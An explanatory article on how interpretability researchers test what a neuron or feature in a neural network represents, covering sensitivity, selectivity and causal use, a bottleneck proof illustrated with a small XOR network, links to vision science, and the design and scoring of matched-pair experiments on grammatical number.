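# Distinguishable inputs as a test of what a neuron represents

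## Neurons, activations and three claims about them

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside trained neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots. In one basic experiment, researchers change one property of an input, keep the rest fixed, and check whether a chosen number inside the network changes. Two sentences might differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural, or two images only in the angle of a line. If the network gives the two inputs different outputs, something inside it must also differ. When researchers find a number that changes, they tend to say that this part of the network "represents" that property. That claim can mean several things, some of which need much more evidence than others.

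### Layers, neurons and tokens

A trained network is a fixed function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes standing for pieces of text, and outputs other numbers. The same input always gives the same output. A chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary only because the software around the network draws at random from the probabilities the network outputs. The network is made of layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A *neuron* is a single unit of a layer, and its *activation* is the number it outputs for a given input.

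Feucht and Bau (2024) work through a toy example in *Neuron Interpretation*. The previous layer produces activations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron of the next layer multiplies each activation by its corresponding weight (0.34, −0.02 and 1.01) and adds the results to get 0.666. It then applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron outputs 0.666. The second neuron, with its own weights, outputs 1.57. The third neuron's sum is about −3.02, so it outputs 0.

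If the first incoming activation then rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the first neuron goes up to 0.70, the second drops to 1.45, and the third stays at 0 because its sum is still negative. Someone watching only the third neuron would see no change. Experiments on real networks make the same comparison with thousands of neurons and with inputs that people can read or look at.

The *layer state* is the full list of activations at one layer. Training fixes the weights, while the layer state is different for each input. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to the instructions of a compiled computer program and the activations to the variables in its memory. Someone reverse engineering such a program has no variable names and must work out what each variable represents. Olah thinks that working out what neurons represent is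 arguably the central task in understanding a network too.

Many image networks are convolutional. They slide one small set of weights, called a filter, across the whole picture, which produces a map of activations, called a channel, instead of a single number. A neuron in such a network is one channel at one position, though many papers use the word for the whole channel, as Feucht and Bau point out. A language model splits its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Every layer produces a separate list of activations at every token position, so "the layer state" usually means the list at one position. In "The dogs bark", the same neuron has one activation at "dogs" and another at "bark", so an experimenter has to say which of them a claim is about.

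### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons represent nearly one thing. Feucht and Bau describe work by Wes Gurnee and coauthors, who found single neurons in the middle layers of language models that respond to text being Python code. But *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that most neurons in transformers, the design behind current language models, respond to a wide range of seemingly unrelated inputs, and that both kinds of neuron can occur in the same layer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* shows one in an image network that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are usually called *polysemantic*, and He, Achterberg and colleagues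 (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, relate this to what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity in the brain.

A common explanation, called superposition, is that networks have more properties to keep track of than they have neurons, so several properties share the same neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives about the smallest possible example, in which two properties share one number. The number is +1 if only the first property is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. If both are present, they cancel to 0, and the input becomes indistinguishable from one with neither. If the properties occur independently, each on one input in a hundred, this happens on only one input in ten thousand, so rare properties can share a number with little loss of information.

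A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues also describe a network with two neurons and two properties, where each property could have its own neuron but the network happens to store them at a 45-degree angle to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both properties. The two directions are orthogonal, so rotating the axes back recovers both properties completely.

Either way, the neuron may be the wrong thing to measure. The alternative is a direction, which is a fixed weighted sum of the activations in a layer and gives one number per input, just as a neuron does. A *feature* is a direction that researchers interpret as one unit, although it spans many neurons. (Much of the literature also uses "feature" for the property of the input, such as being plural.) Olah concedes that the term is surprisingly hard to define satisfactorily. A car detector seems like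 a real unit and a "car and cat detector" like an arbitrary mixture, but both qualify if any function of the input counts as a feature.

Researchers often find features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller piece of machinery that they train on the first network's activations. It has two halves. The encoder turns the layer state x, a list of n numbers, into a much longer list f, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from f. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many inputs:

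‖x − decoder(f)‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt layer state. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in the long list, weighted by λ. The total is lowest when most of the list is zero for any given input and the few nonzero entries together reconstruct the layer state. Each entry is the activation of one feature. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) reports that these features often correspond to specific tokens, grammatical structures or patterns of meaning.

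A feature has an activation for every input, so an experimenter can study it exactly as they would a neuron, and it needs the same scrutiny. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and coauthors constrained sparse autoencoders so that their directions barely moved from their random starting points. The constrained autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Even a tidy label for a feature is therefore a guess that needs testing, and a good score on a benchmark of such labels needs testing too.

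### Tuning curves

Comparing two inputs gives only one difference in activation, so if the property comes in degrees, as the angle of a line does, it is better to test many values and plot the activation against them in a *tuning curve*. The method comes from recordings of single cells in animals, especially David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the cat's visual cortex, which was under way by 1958 and is recounted in *The life of the cortical column*.

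A neuron may best encode stimuli other than the one that makes it respond most, so naming it after that stimulus can mislead. Butts and Goldman (2006) show why in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*. A typical tuning curve is a hump. It is flat at its peak, so small changes to the stimulus there hardly alter the response, and neighbouring stimuli are easiest to tell apart on the steep sides. In their model neuron with little noise, the best-encoded stimuli were 37 degrees from the peak. When they made the noise four times as large, the best-encoded stimulus moved to the peak, because only the strongest responses still stood out from the noise.

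An artificial neuron has no noise of this kind, because the same input always produces the same activation. But Butts and Goldman also count any aspect of the stimulus that the tuning curve leaves out as a source of variability, and this source affects artificial neurons too. A neuron tuned to the angle of a line may have different activations for a thick line and a thin one at the same angle. An experimenter may also see almost no difference in activation between two angles close to the peak, even if the neuron responds strongly to angle.

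### What "represents" can mean

Neuroscientists have been arguing about the word "representation" for longer than AI researchers have. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) cite survey evidence that neuroscientists are very unsure which kinds of findings count as evidence for a representation. Much of their remedy is to separate the different claims people make when they use the word. Three of those claims matter for artificial networks, and a made-up neuron shows how they differ. Suppose a neuron in a language model has a high activation at "dogs" and a low one at "dog", and someone has labelled it the plural-noun neuron.

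At its weakest, the label could mean *sensitivity*, which is that the activation changes when the property changes. Pohl and colleagues score this as the share of the uncertainty about the property that the activation removes, I(s; r)/H(s), where s is the property, r is the response, H(s) is the uncertainty about s beforehand, and I(s; r) is the amount by which knowing r reduces it. The score runs from 0 to 1. If "dog" and "dogs" are the only inputs, our neuron scores 1, because we can tell from its activation which word went in.

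That perfect score is weak evidence that the neuron represents plural nouns, because the neuron might be responding to a final "s". If the test words are instead "dogs", "children", "child" and "runs", a final-s neuron is active for "dogs" and "runs" and inactive for the other two. Each pair contains one plural noun, so the activation no longer indicates whether a word is a plural noun, and the sensitivity score falls from 1 to 0 even though only the list of words has changed. Pohl and colleagues make the same point with apples. If all the ripe apples in an experiment are red and all the unripe ones are green, a brain response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Including apples that are both ripe and green solves this problem.

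So people who talk about a plural-noun neuron usually mean the stronger claim of *selectivity*, that the activation changes with the property and with little else. Pohl and colleagues divide this into two measurements. Specificity, I(s; r)/H(r), is the share of the response's variation that the property accounts for. Invariance measures whether other properties still change the response when the property of interest is held fixed. A polysemantic neuron that also responds to dates can be highly sensitive to plural nouns but have low selectivity for them.

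Some words test selectivity more strictly than others. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions "deer", which has the same form in the singular and the plural, so a model has to get its number from context, as in "One deer". If a neuron's activation at "deer" differs after "one" and after "three", the noun's ending can't explain the difference, but the numeral still could. Selectivity comes in degrees, and the strength of a claim that a neuron is selective depends on which alternatives were tested.

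Even if the neuron passes every such test, the network may not use the information it carries. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it, though people don't use the ink to find their way around. Yetman therefore adds three conditions for calling a state a representation: the system can exploit the information, doing so enables reliable behaviour related to the property the information is about, and the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour. Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether all of them are necessary.

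The third claim is *use*. English uses "are" after "the dogs" and "is" after "the dog". If the model relies on our neuron to choose between them, then lowering its activation to the singular value while the model reads "the dogs" should make "is" more likely. If it doesn't, the neuron may receive the information from elsewhere and pass nothing on, or the model may have a second copy. Pohl and colleagues hold that use is causal and that the strongest evidence for it comes from changing the response directly while leaving the stimulus alone. Their standard example is a 1990 experiment in which Salzman, Britten and Newsome electrically stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to one direction of motion, which biased monkeys' reports of what they saw towards that direction.

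Some real neurons are a little like the imaginary one. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) examined an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory, and found units that track whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The weights from these units to singular verb forms were clearly separated from the weights to plural forms, with signs that fitted the way the units encoded number. Two arbitrarily chosen units showed no such separation. We would expect this pattern if the network used the number units to pick the verb form, so it is better evidence of use than a changed activation, but the weights alone don't show how much the choice depends on those units.

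The three claims don't form a sequence in which each implies the one before it. For example, a neuron that responds to both plural nouns and dates isn't selective, but the network might still rely on it for verbs. Shi and colleagues, who grade claims about features on a finer scale of six levels, give the same warning about their levels. It is still fairly clear how to test each claim. Changing one property of an input and measuring the activation tests sensitivity directly. The same experiment can test selectivity if it has good controls, meaning further inputs that vary the likely alternatives. Testing use requires changing the activation itself inside the network.

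## Why different outputs require different activations

There is a short proof that inputs with different outputs must also produce different activations in any set of neurons that the input's whole effect passes through. The proof rarely applies to a single neuron, because some of the input's effect almost always bypasses it.

Write f for the network and x for an input. Suppose the computation has two stages. The first turns the input into a set of activations, h(x). The second, g, works out the output from those activations and nothing else:

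f(x) = g(h(x))

Take two inputs, x and x′. If h(x) = h(x′), then the outputs g(h(x)) and g(h(x′)) are equal, because g is a fixed function. So if the outputs differ, h(x) and h(x′) must differ too.

The converse, that different activations always lead to different outputs, doesn't follow. An image classifier might choose one of a thousand labels, but a layer with thousands of neurons can be in far more than a thousand states, so many states must lead to the same label. The converse holds only if g is *injective*, meaning that it never sends two different inputs to the same output.

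The output in this proof can be anything the network computes from h, including the activation of one neuron in a later layer. If that neuron's activation differs between two inputs, the activations feeding into it must differ too.

### A network with two hidden neurons

A very small network is enough to show which inferences work. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and two neurons between the inputs and the output:

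h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

For the input 11 (both inputs on), h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0. For 00, the sum inside h2 is −1, which ReLU turns into 0.

| Input | h1 | h2 | Layer state | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | (2, 1) | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, a function known as "exclusive or".

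Inputs 01 and 10 share the layer state (1, 0), so nothing the network computes after this layer can differ between them, including the output. Inputs 00 and 11 also have the same output, but their layer states are different. Both neurons change between them, and the changes cancel because h1 adds 2 to the output and h2 subtracts 2. Inputs 00 and 01 have different outputs, and the difference comes entirely from h1 because h2 is 0 for both.

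| What the experimenter observes | What they conclude | Valid? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer states are the same | The outputs are the same | Yes | 01 and 10 |
| The outputs differ | The layer states differ | Yes | 00 and 01 |
| One neuron's activation differs | The layer states differ | Yes | 01 and 11, at h2 |
| The layer states differ | The outputs differ | No | 00 and 11 |
| The outputs are the same | The layer states are the same | No | 00 and 11 |
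| The outputs differ | A chosen neuron's activation differs | No | 00 and 01, at h2 |
| A chosen neuron's activation is the same | The outputs are the same | No | 00 and 01, at h2 |
| A chosen neuron's activation differs | The outputs differ | No | 00 and 11, at either neuron |

The neuron h2 lowers the output for 11 from 2 to 0. Comparing only 00 with 01 could wrongly suggest that h2 has no effect on the output, because the output changes while h2 stays at 0. The other neuron, h1, differs for every pair of inputs with different outputs. The proof doesn't guarantee this, but it happens here because the value of h1 determines the value of h2.

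### Bottlenecks

The proof requires g to compute the output from h alone. A set of activations that meets this condition is a *bottleneck*, so the input can affect the output only through it. In the small network, the pair (h1, h2) is a bottleneck, but h2 alone isn't. If every layer takes its inputs only from the layer before, then every complete layer state is a bottleneck, and two inputs with different outputs must be distinguishable at every layer.

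Many modern networks have *skip connections*, which carry activations past a layer and add them back in later. Suppose a layer consists of one neuron that computes ReLU(x − 5), and a skip connection adds x itself to the result. Inputs 1 and 2 both give the neuron an activation of 0, but the outputs are 1 and 2, because the skip connection carried the difference past the neuron. An experimenter can fix this by measuring after the skip connection has rejoined. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. The running total, taken at every token position, is a bottleneck, unlike the part that any one layer adds to it.

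Token positions matter because later layers can read from earlier positions. A language model continuing "The dog near the car" and "The dogs near the car" should favour "is" for the first and "are" for the second. Halfway through the network, the layer state at "car" could be identical in the two sentences, because a later layer can still get the number of the noun from the position of "dog" or "dogs". Finding no change at "car" in a middle layer therefore doesn't show that the network has lost the information that the noun is plural. After the last layer that reads from other positions, the state at "car" is a bottleneck for the next word, because the model predicts that word from this state alone. No layer can show a difference at "The", because these models read from left to right and the changed word comes later.

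A bottleneck in a real network usually contains thousands of numbers or more. The proof shows that at least one of them differs, but not which one or by how much. Researchers have also proved that typical language models are injective from prompt to layer state, so almost any two prompts produce different layer states, whether or not their outputs differ. Finding a difference in the whole layer state is therefore uninformative, and experimenters have to test particular neurons and features, which the proof doesn't cover.

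### Later layers cannot restore a lost distinction

Information theory has a graded version of the principle, known as the data-processing inequality. If the output y depends on the input only through a bottleneck h, then for any property s of the input,

I(s; y) ≤ I(s; h)

Here I is the reduction in uncertainty that Pohl and colleagues use to score sensitivity. The output y can't carry more information about a property than the bottleneck h does, because y can be calculated from h. Anyone who knows h therefore learns nothing more about the property from y.

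The small network loses information in this way. Suppose all four inputs are equally likely and the property is whether x1 is on, which is one bit of uncertainty. The layer state determines x1 for 00 and 11 but leaves both values equally likely for 01 and 10, so on average it carries half a bit about x1. The output carries no information about x1, because x1 is on for one of the two inputs that give 0 and one of the two that give 1. Adding layers after this output wouldn't recover x1.

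The inequality can fail for a set of activations that isn't a bottleneck. For example, if the property is whether exactly one input is on, the output carries the full bit, while h2 carries only about 0.31 bits. The rest of the output's information comes from h1.

Later layers can still make a distinction easier to use, which is a large part of what layers are for. For example, no weighted sum of x1 and x2, compared with a threshold, picks out the inputs with exactly one of them on. Both weights would have to be above the threshold, while 0 (the sum for input 00) and the two weights added together (the sum for 11) would have to be at or below it. This is impossible, because the threshold would then be at least 0, and two numbers above such a threshold add up to a number that is also above it. Reversing the comparison leads to the same contradiction. In the hidden layer, however, the weighted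 sum h1 − 2·h2 separates these inputs from the other two, even though the layer has discarded the difference between 01 and 10.

### Brindley, Teller and the converse

Vision scientists debated this principle long before anyone applied it to language models, because they wanted to know what a person's reports of seeing could prove about the nervous system. Davida Teller laid out the argument in "Linking Propositions" (1984), which Noe and Thompson (2002) reprinted in *Vision and Mind*. In 1896 G. E. Müller had proposed as an axiom that equal sensations go with equal physical processes and different sensations with different processes, "and conversely". In 1960 the physiologist G. S. Brindley kept only one part of this. He wrote that if two stimuli cause physically indistinguishable signals to travel from the sense organs to the brain, the sensations that the person reports must also be indistinguishable,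 though he suspected that this might be a truism.

Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013), in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, restate the hypothesis as the claim that sensations are a function of brain states. In their example, two lights that cause the same amount of absorption in each of the eye's three types of cone must look the same, whatever wavelengths they contain. But lights that look the same don't necessarily have the same effect on the cones. They point to central achromatopsia, in which brain damage takes away colour vision, so two lights can look alike even if the cones respond to them quite differently.

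In the proof, h corresponds to the signals from the sense organs, and g to the rest of the brain. The correspondence is imperfect because the brain can respond differently to the same visual input. Movshon (2013), in *Three comments on Teller's "bridge locus"*, mentions evidence that people perceive the same scene differently when experimenters ask them to make different judgments about it. A language model's instructions and the earlier conversation are part of its input, so an experimenter can hold them fixed.

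Brindley gave a special status to Class A experiments, in which people judge only whether two sensations are the same or different. He put experiments that ask what something looks like in Class B, and thought no rigorous principle connected their results to physiology. Boynton and Onley criticized that special status in *Vision Research* in 1962. Teller was also more tolerant than Brindley. She asked which of the statements that lacked rigour visual scientists relied on and how far each could be trusted, rather than rejecting them all.

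Teller considered two statements practically axiomatic: that identical physiological states lead to identical sensations, and its contrapositive, that different sensations require different states. In her view, Brindley's version restates a general scientific axiom, that later levels of a system can't recreate information lost at an earlier one. The converse, that identical sensations imply identical states, isn't generally true, because signals that differ in the eye can become the same later in the visual system. Teller therefore proposed a weaker version of the converse, that if a person can't distinguish two stimuli, their signals must become indistinguishable somewhere in the visual system, at or before the neurons whose activity immediately underlies perception. She and Edward Pugh had named those neurons the "bridge locus".

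As Teller admitted, even the weaker version isn't logically necessary, since several states of the bridge locus might produce the same sensation. Her colleague Walter Makous pointed out that this version becomes a tautology if motor neurons count, because identical responses must involve indistinguishable signals at least there. The small network has the same problem, because inputs 00 and 11 become indistinguishable only at the output, where we already knew they gave the same result.

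Teller still thought the converse was worth using until someone found a counterexample to the careful version. It had worked well before. For example, metamers (lights of different wavelengths that look identical) led researchers to the idea that colour vision depends on only a few kinds of receptor. But those researchers couldn't observe the receptors directly. Anyone studying an artificial network can read its activations, so they have little reason to infer from identical outputs that the activations are identical.

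An equally easy mistake in the other direction is to find a pattern in the activations and assume that it survives to the output. Teller's example is Mach bands, the illusory light and dark bands that people see at the two ends of a gradual change in brightness. Textbooks explained the bands by pointing to certain cells in the retina that fire most and least at about those places. Teller called this a "nothing mucks it up" theory because it works only if every later stage preserves the pattern, and the textbooks didn't explain how the later stages would do so. In the small network, the step from the layer state to the output completely removes the difference between 00 and 11.

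Teller also recommended describing a neuron by its *equivalence classes*, the groups of stimuli that give it the same response. A cone most sensitive to light of 570 nanometres isn't a detector of that light, because a brighter light of another wavelength can have the same effect on it. Peter Lennie and Anthony Movshon showed cats moving gratings that varied in orientation, contrast and bar spacing, and found sets of quite different gratings that produced identical responses from the same cell in the visual cortex.

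Sorting the four inputs of the small network in this way gives a handy test for a bottleneck:

- **Layer state:** {00}, {01, 10}, {11}
- **Output:** {00, 11}, {01, 10}
- **h2 alone:** {00, 01, 10}, {11}

Inputs that produce the same activation at a bottleneck must also produce the same output. The layer state meets this condition. h2 doesn't, because the large group of inputs that share one h2 value includes inputs with both outputs, so h2 can't be a bottleneck. Meeting the condition isn't enough to make something a bottleneck, though. h1 meets it, because it groups the inputs the same way the layer state does, but h1 isn't a bottleneck because the output also depends on h2.

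A bottleneck is much harder to find in a brain than in an artificial network. Teller and Pugh assumed that vision was a chain of fixed steps, each determining the next. Movshon objects that the cortex isn't wired that way. In 1991 anatomists knew of fewer than a third of the possible connections between areas of the visual cortex. By the time he wrote, they had found at least two thirds, and signals could take many routes, some of them looping back. He thinks the bridge locus is too "complex and amorphous" to be of much use, though not a false idea. An artificial network can also have many parallel routes, but its builders have the full wiring diagram and can check which sets of activations together cover every route.

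### Noise

Horace Barlow and others raised another objection to Brindley's hypothesis. They argued that even the same stimulus produces a different response each time, so a real nervous system may never have two identical physiological states for the hypothesis to apply to. *Sense and the Single Neuron* (Parker and Newsome, 1998) describes a 1942 experiment by Hecht and colleagues in which people looked for very weak flashes in the dark. Over a range of intensities, the same person saw some flashes and missed others of the same intensity. The variation came partly from the light, because a weak flash doesn't always deliver the same number of photons, and partly from inside the visual system. Light-sensitive molecules in the eye occasionally change shape spontaneously, as if light had struck them.

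Single nerve fibres vary as well. In 1947 Hartline and colleagues recorded from one fibre in the optic nerve of a horseshoe crab and counted how often a flash made it fire at least once, twice or three times. They plotted the results against the intensity of the flash and got curves very much like those of the human observers.

Teller answered Barlow by making the principle statistical. If two stimuli produce the same distribution of neural responses over many trials, they produce the same distribution of reports, so if people can reliably tell the stimuli apart, the distributions of neural responses must differ. Experimenters then need a measurable definition of "the same". Morgan and colleagues count two lights as matching if an observer who has to distinguish them does no better than chance.

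Morgan and colleagues also write that if a person can discriminate between two stimuli, at least one neuron must be able to do so too. In a network without noise, this holds at every bottleneck, because two lists of numbers can't differ unless at least one entry does. With noise, it can fail at a given stage. For example, two neurons might each be active on half of the trials, whichever of two stimuli is shown. With one stimulus, they are always both active or both inactive, and with the other, exactly one of them is always active. Neither neuron's activity alone provides any information about which stimulus was shown, but the activity of the two together is always enough to tell. If these two neurons were the inputs to the small network above, its output neuron would distinguish the stimuli one stage later, because its output would always be 0 for one and 1 for the other.

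A trained network produces exactly the same activations each time it gets the same input, so experimenters don't need to average over repetitions. Running two inputs once each is enough to show whether they are distinguishable at a particular neuron. The one practical exception is due to rounding, because parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order between runs, which may change the last few digits. Running the same input twice gives an idea of how large this effect is.

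Any difference clearly larger than that is real, even if it is tiny. But a claim about plural nouns covers far more than one pair of words, and the difference in a neuron's activation between singular and plural will vary across nouns and sentences. Experimenters who want to make that claim therefore need many pairs, and statistics to analyze them.

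## Designing and scoring an experiment that changes one variable

Changing "The key to the cabinet" to "The keys to the cabinet" makes the subject plural, but it also swaps one word for another, adds an "s" and usually makes the word rarer. Any of these changes could explain a difference in a neuron's activation. A good experiment includes sentences that separate these explanations, and is scored in a way that shows whether the result is likely to hold for untested sentences.

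### A hypothesis and a rival

"This neuron represents plural nouns" is hard to test because it leaves open what result would count against it. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) show how to make such a claim testable. They start with the claim that feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function, which is too vague to be proven false. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable but weak, because finding some wouldn't show that the network needs them. In the strongest version of their example, they add a competing explanation, that networks rely on directions spread across many neurons, and specify which result each explanation predicts.

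Suppose the hypothesis is that a neuron's activation at the last word of "The key to the cabinet" depends on whether the subject is plural. One rival is that it depends on the nearest noun. Another is that any plural noun so far will do. Four sentences are enough to tell these apart:

| Sentence | Follows the subject | Follows the nearest noun | Follows any plural noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | low | low | low |
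| The keys to the cabinet | high | low | high |
| The key to the cabinets | low | high | high |
| The keys to the cabinets | high | high | high |

An experimenter who tried only the first and last sentences would get the same result whichever explanation was right.

This mistake is easy to make with real models. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* describes a sparse autoencoder feature in Pythia-70m, a small language model. In ordinary runs on sentences like "The dogs that the woman sees", the feature's activation followed the number of the second noun ("woman"), not that of the subject ("dogs"). But when the researchers forced the feature to a high value at the end of these sentences, the model became more likely to produce a plural verb, so the feature looked like a marker of plural subjects.

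The experimenter also has to say exactly which property the experiment tests. "Plural" could mean that a noun is grammatically plural or that there is more than one object, and these usually go together. "Scissors" separates them, because the word takes a plural verb even when it refers to a single object.

### Matched pairs and control edits

A *matched pair* is two inputs that differ in the property under test and, as far as possible, in nothing else. Image researchers can sometimes come close to this by drawing their own stimuli, such as curves. It's harder with words, because changing an English noun from singular to plural usually changes the form of the word too.

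*Control edits* deal with the differences that remain. They change the input by a similar amount but leave the property under test unchanged. Each edit below would change the activation of a neuron that responds to one particular alternative to number, but shouldn't affect a neuron that responds only to number.

| What changes along with number | What the neuron might respond to | Control edit |
|---|---|---|
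| Token identity | The word "keys" itself | Replace "keys" with "lamps" |
| Spelling | A final "s" | Replace "key" with "lens" |
| Word frequency | Rarer words | Replace "key" with a singular noun about as rare as "keys" |
| Token count | Position in the sentence | Replace "The key" with "The old key" |

None of these edits changes only one variable, since replacing "key" with "lens" changes the meaning as well as the ending. If the activation stays the same, the experimenter can rule out both the ending and that change of meaning as explanations for it. If the activation changes, the experimenter needs more edits to find out why.

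The choice of nouns can also help separate number from spelling and word frequency. "Child" and "children" differ in number, but neither ends in "s", and "parent" is used more often in the plural. Another option is to invent a noun. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) tests whether models choose the right verb in sentences with real nouns, then replaces those nouns with "wug" and "wugs". This avoids differences in how common the real nouns are in ordinary text, though "wugs" still ends in "s".

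Changing a word can also change the number of tokens, a problem specific to language models. In Pythia's vocabulary, "uphold" is one token, but "upholds" is two, "up" and "holds". If a plural noun splits in this way, every later word moves one place to the right, and the activation of a position-sensitive neuron could change for that reason alone. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* avoids this by using only nouns whose singular and plural are both single tokens, which left 1,700 pairs. It also leaves out words like "houses", which can be a plural noun or a singular verb.

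### Why one background isn't enough

The background is everything in the input except the property under test, and it can change the result. In the small network from the previous section, neuron h2 computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Switching x1 on raises h2 from 0 to 1 when x2 is 1, but leaves h2 at 0 when x2 is 0. Someone who tested only with x2 at 0 would wrongly conclude that h2 is insensitive to x1.

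The remedy is a *factorial design*, which tests every combination of the chosen properties. The four key-and-cabinet sentences are a factorial design with two properties, each with two values. They provide two tests of the subject's number, one with "cabinet" and one with "cabinets", and two tests of the second noun's number.

A factorial design yields two numbers for each property. The first is the average change when the property changes. The second is the *interaction*, which is how much that change depends on the other property. For x1 in the small network, they come out like this:

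| Measured at | Change when x2 = 0 | Change when x2 = 1 | Average | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| h2 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output y | +1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

In the last row, switching x1 on always changes the output, but the two changes have opposite signs and cancel when averaged. An experimenter who tested many backgrounds but looked only at the average would miss the effect.

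Real features depend on the background too. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* found one feature in Pythia-70m that the model uses to produce plural verbs only when other words come between the subject and the verb. Another feature seemed to mark plural nouns but responded specifically to plural nouns for humans, such as "children". Testing it only on "The child plays" and "The children play" would have missed that restriction, which a noun like "keys" would have exposed. The neuroscientist Romain Brette bases a more general argument about neural codes on this kind of context dependence.

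Full factorial designs grow quickly. Ten properties with two values each give 1,024 combinations, so experimenters often sample the combinations at random. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* uses a template that starts with "The", an adjective and a subject, then adds zero to three phrases like "near the cabinet" before the verb. With 25 adjectives, 40 subjects and 88 nouns for the added phrases, one added phrase allows 88,000 combinations, not counting the choice of preposition and verb. The researchers sampled 700 sentence pairs for each number of added phrases.

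That template would need a change before anyone used it to study a neuron. The added nouns always have the opposite number from the subject, because the researchers wanted the verb to be hard to choose. The template would produce "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinet", but not "The key to the cabinet" or "The keys to the cabinets". A neuron that was active whenever the noun nearest the verb was singular would therefore look exactly like a neuron for plural subjects.

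### Decisions to make before looking at the results

The experimenter has to choose which token position to measure. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) sorts the neurons involved in choosing a verb by the token on which they fire. In its sentences, which follow the pattern "The key to the cabinet", these tokens include the subject, the preposition after it and the noun just before the verb. Measuring each position is a separate experiment, so an experimenter who measures them all and reports only the best one leaves out the results of the others.

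Psychologists call choices like this *researcher degrees of freedom*. Others include when to stop collecting data, which observations to drop and which conditions to combine. Leavitt and Morcos warn that inspecting pictures of what neurons respond to adds more. The answer is to write down the neuron, the token position, the direction of the expected change and the score before running the test. When many findings in psychology failed to replicate, one response was *preregistration*, in which researchers publish such a plan in advance.

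*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports activations at one position, where the model predicts the verb. One neuron there has a mean activation of −0.06 over 96 sentences with singular subjects and 2.88 over 96 with plural subjects. Another has the opposite pattern, with means of 1.67 for singular and −0.05 for plural.

Experimenters often don't know in advance which neuron to test, so they have to search for one. The search is fine as long as it uses different sentences from the test. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons that have nothing to do with grammatical number, and each one's activation is as likely to rise as fall when a noun becomes plural. In a search with six sentence pairs, the chance that a given neuron's activation rises all six times is 1 in 64, so about 156 neurons will pass by luck. On six fresh pairs, only two or three of those 156 are likely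 to pass again.

The fresh sentences should contain new nouns as well as new backgrounds. Otherwise a neuron that responds to a few particular words would pass both rounds. Keeping the final test separate matters even more when an AI agent writes the prompts, because the agent can keep revising them until the neuron's activation changes.

### Separating the effect from the noise

Here is an invented example with six sentences. The first row shows how much the neuron's activation rises when the subject becomes plural. The second shows how much it changes after a control edit to the same sentence.

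| Edit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 0.19 |
| Control | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.26 |

The standard deviation measures how widely the numbers in a row are spread around their mean. Researchers who study perception often summarize two sets of numbers like these with d′ ("d prime"), which divides the distance between the means by the typical spread:

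d′ = (mean for number − mean for control) / √((SD for number² + SD for control²) / 2)

Here the spread is √((0.19² + 0.26²) / 2), or about 0.23, so d′ is 1.05 / 0.23, or about 4.6. If both sets of differences follow bell curves, a d′ of 0 means they overlap completely. At a d′ of 1, a randomly chosen number edit raises the activation more than a randomly chosen control edit about 76% of the time, and at 4.6 it does so more than 99.9% of the time. With only six sentences, though, the estimates of the spread and d′ are rough.

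Repeating a sentence gives the same activation every time, so the "noise" here is variation between sentences, caused by things like the choice of noun or the words around it. In principle the experimenter could trace all of this variation to its causes.

d′ depends heavily on which sentences the experimenter chose. If all six sentences were about keys and cabinets, the spread would probably be smaller and d′ larger, even though the neuron would be the same. A d′ from such similar sentences supports only a narrow claim, and there's little point in comparing it with a d′ from a more varied set.

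Also, d′ doesn't measure how large the change is. Dividing every number in the table by 100 would leave d′ at 4.6. It's therefore worth reporting the mean change as well, preferably next to the neuron's range of activations on ordinary text.

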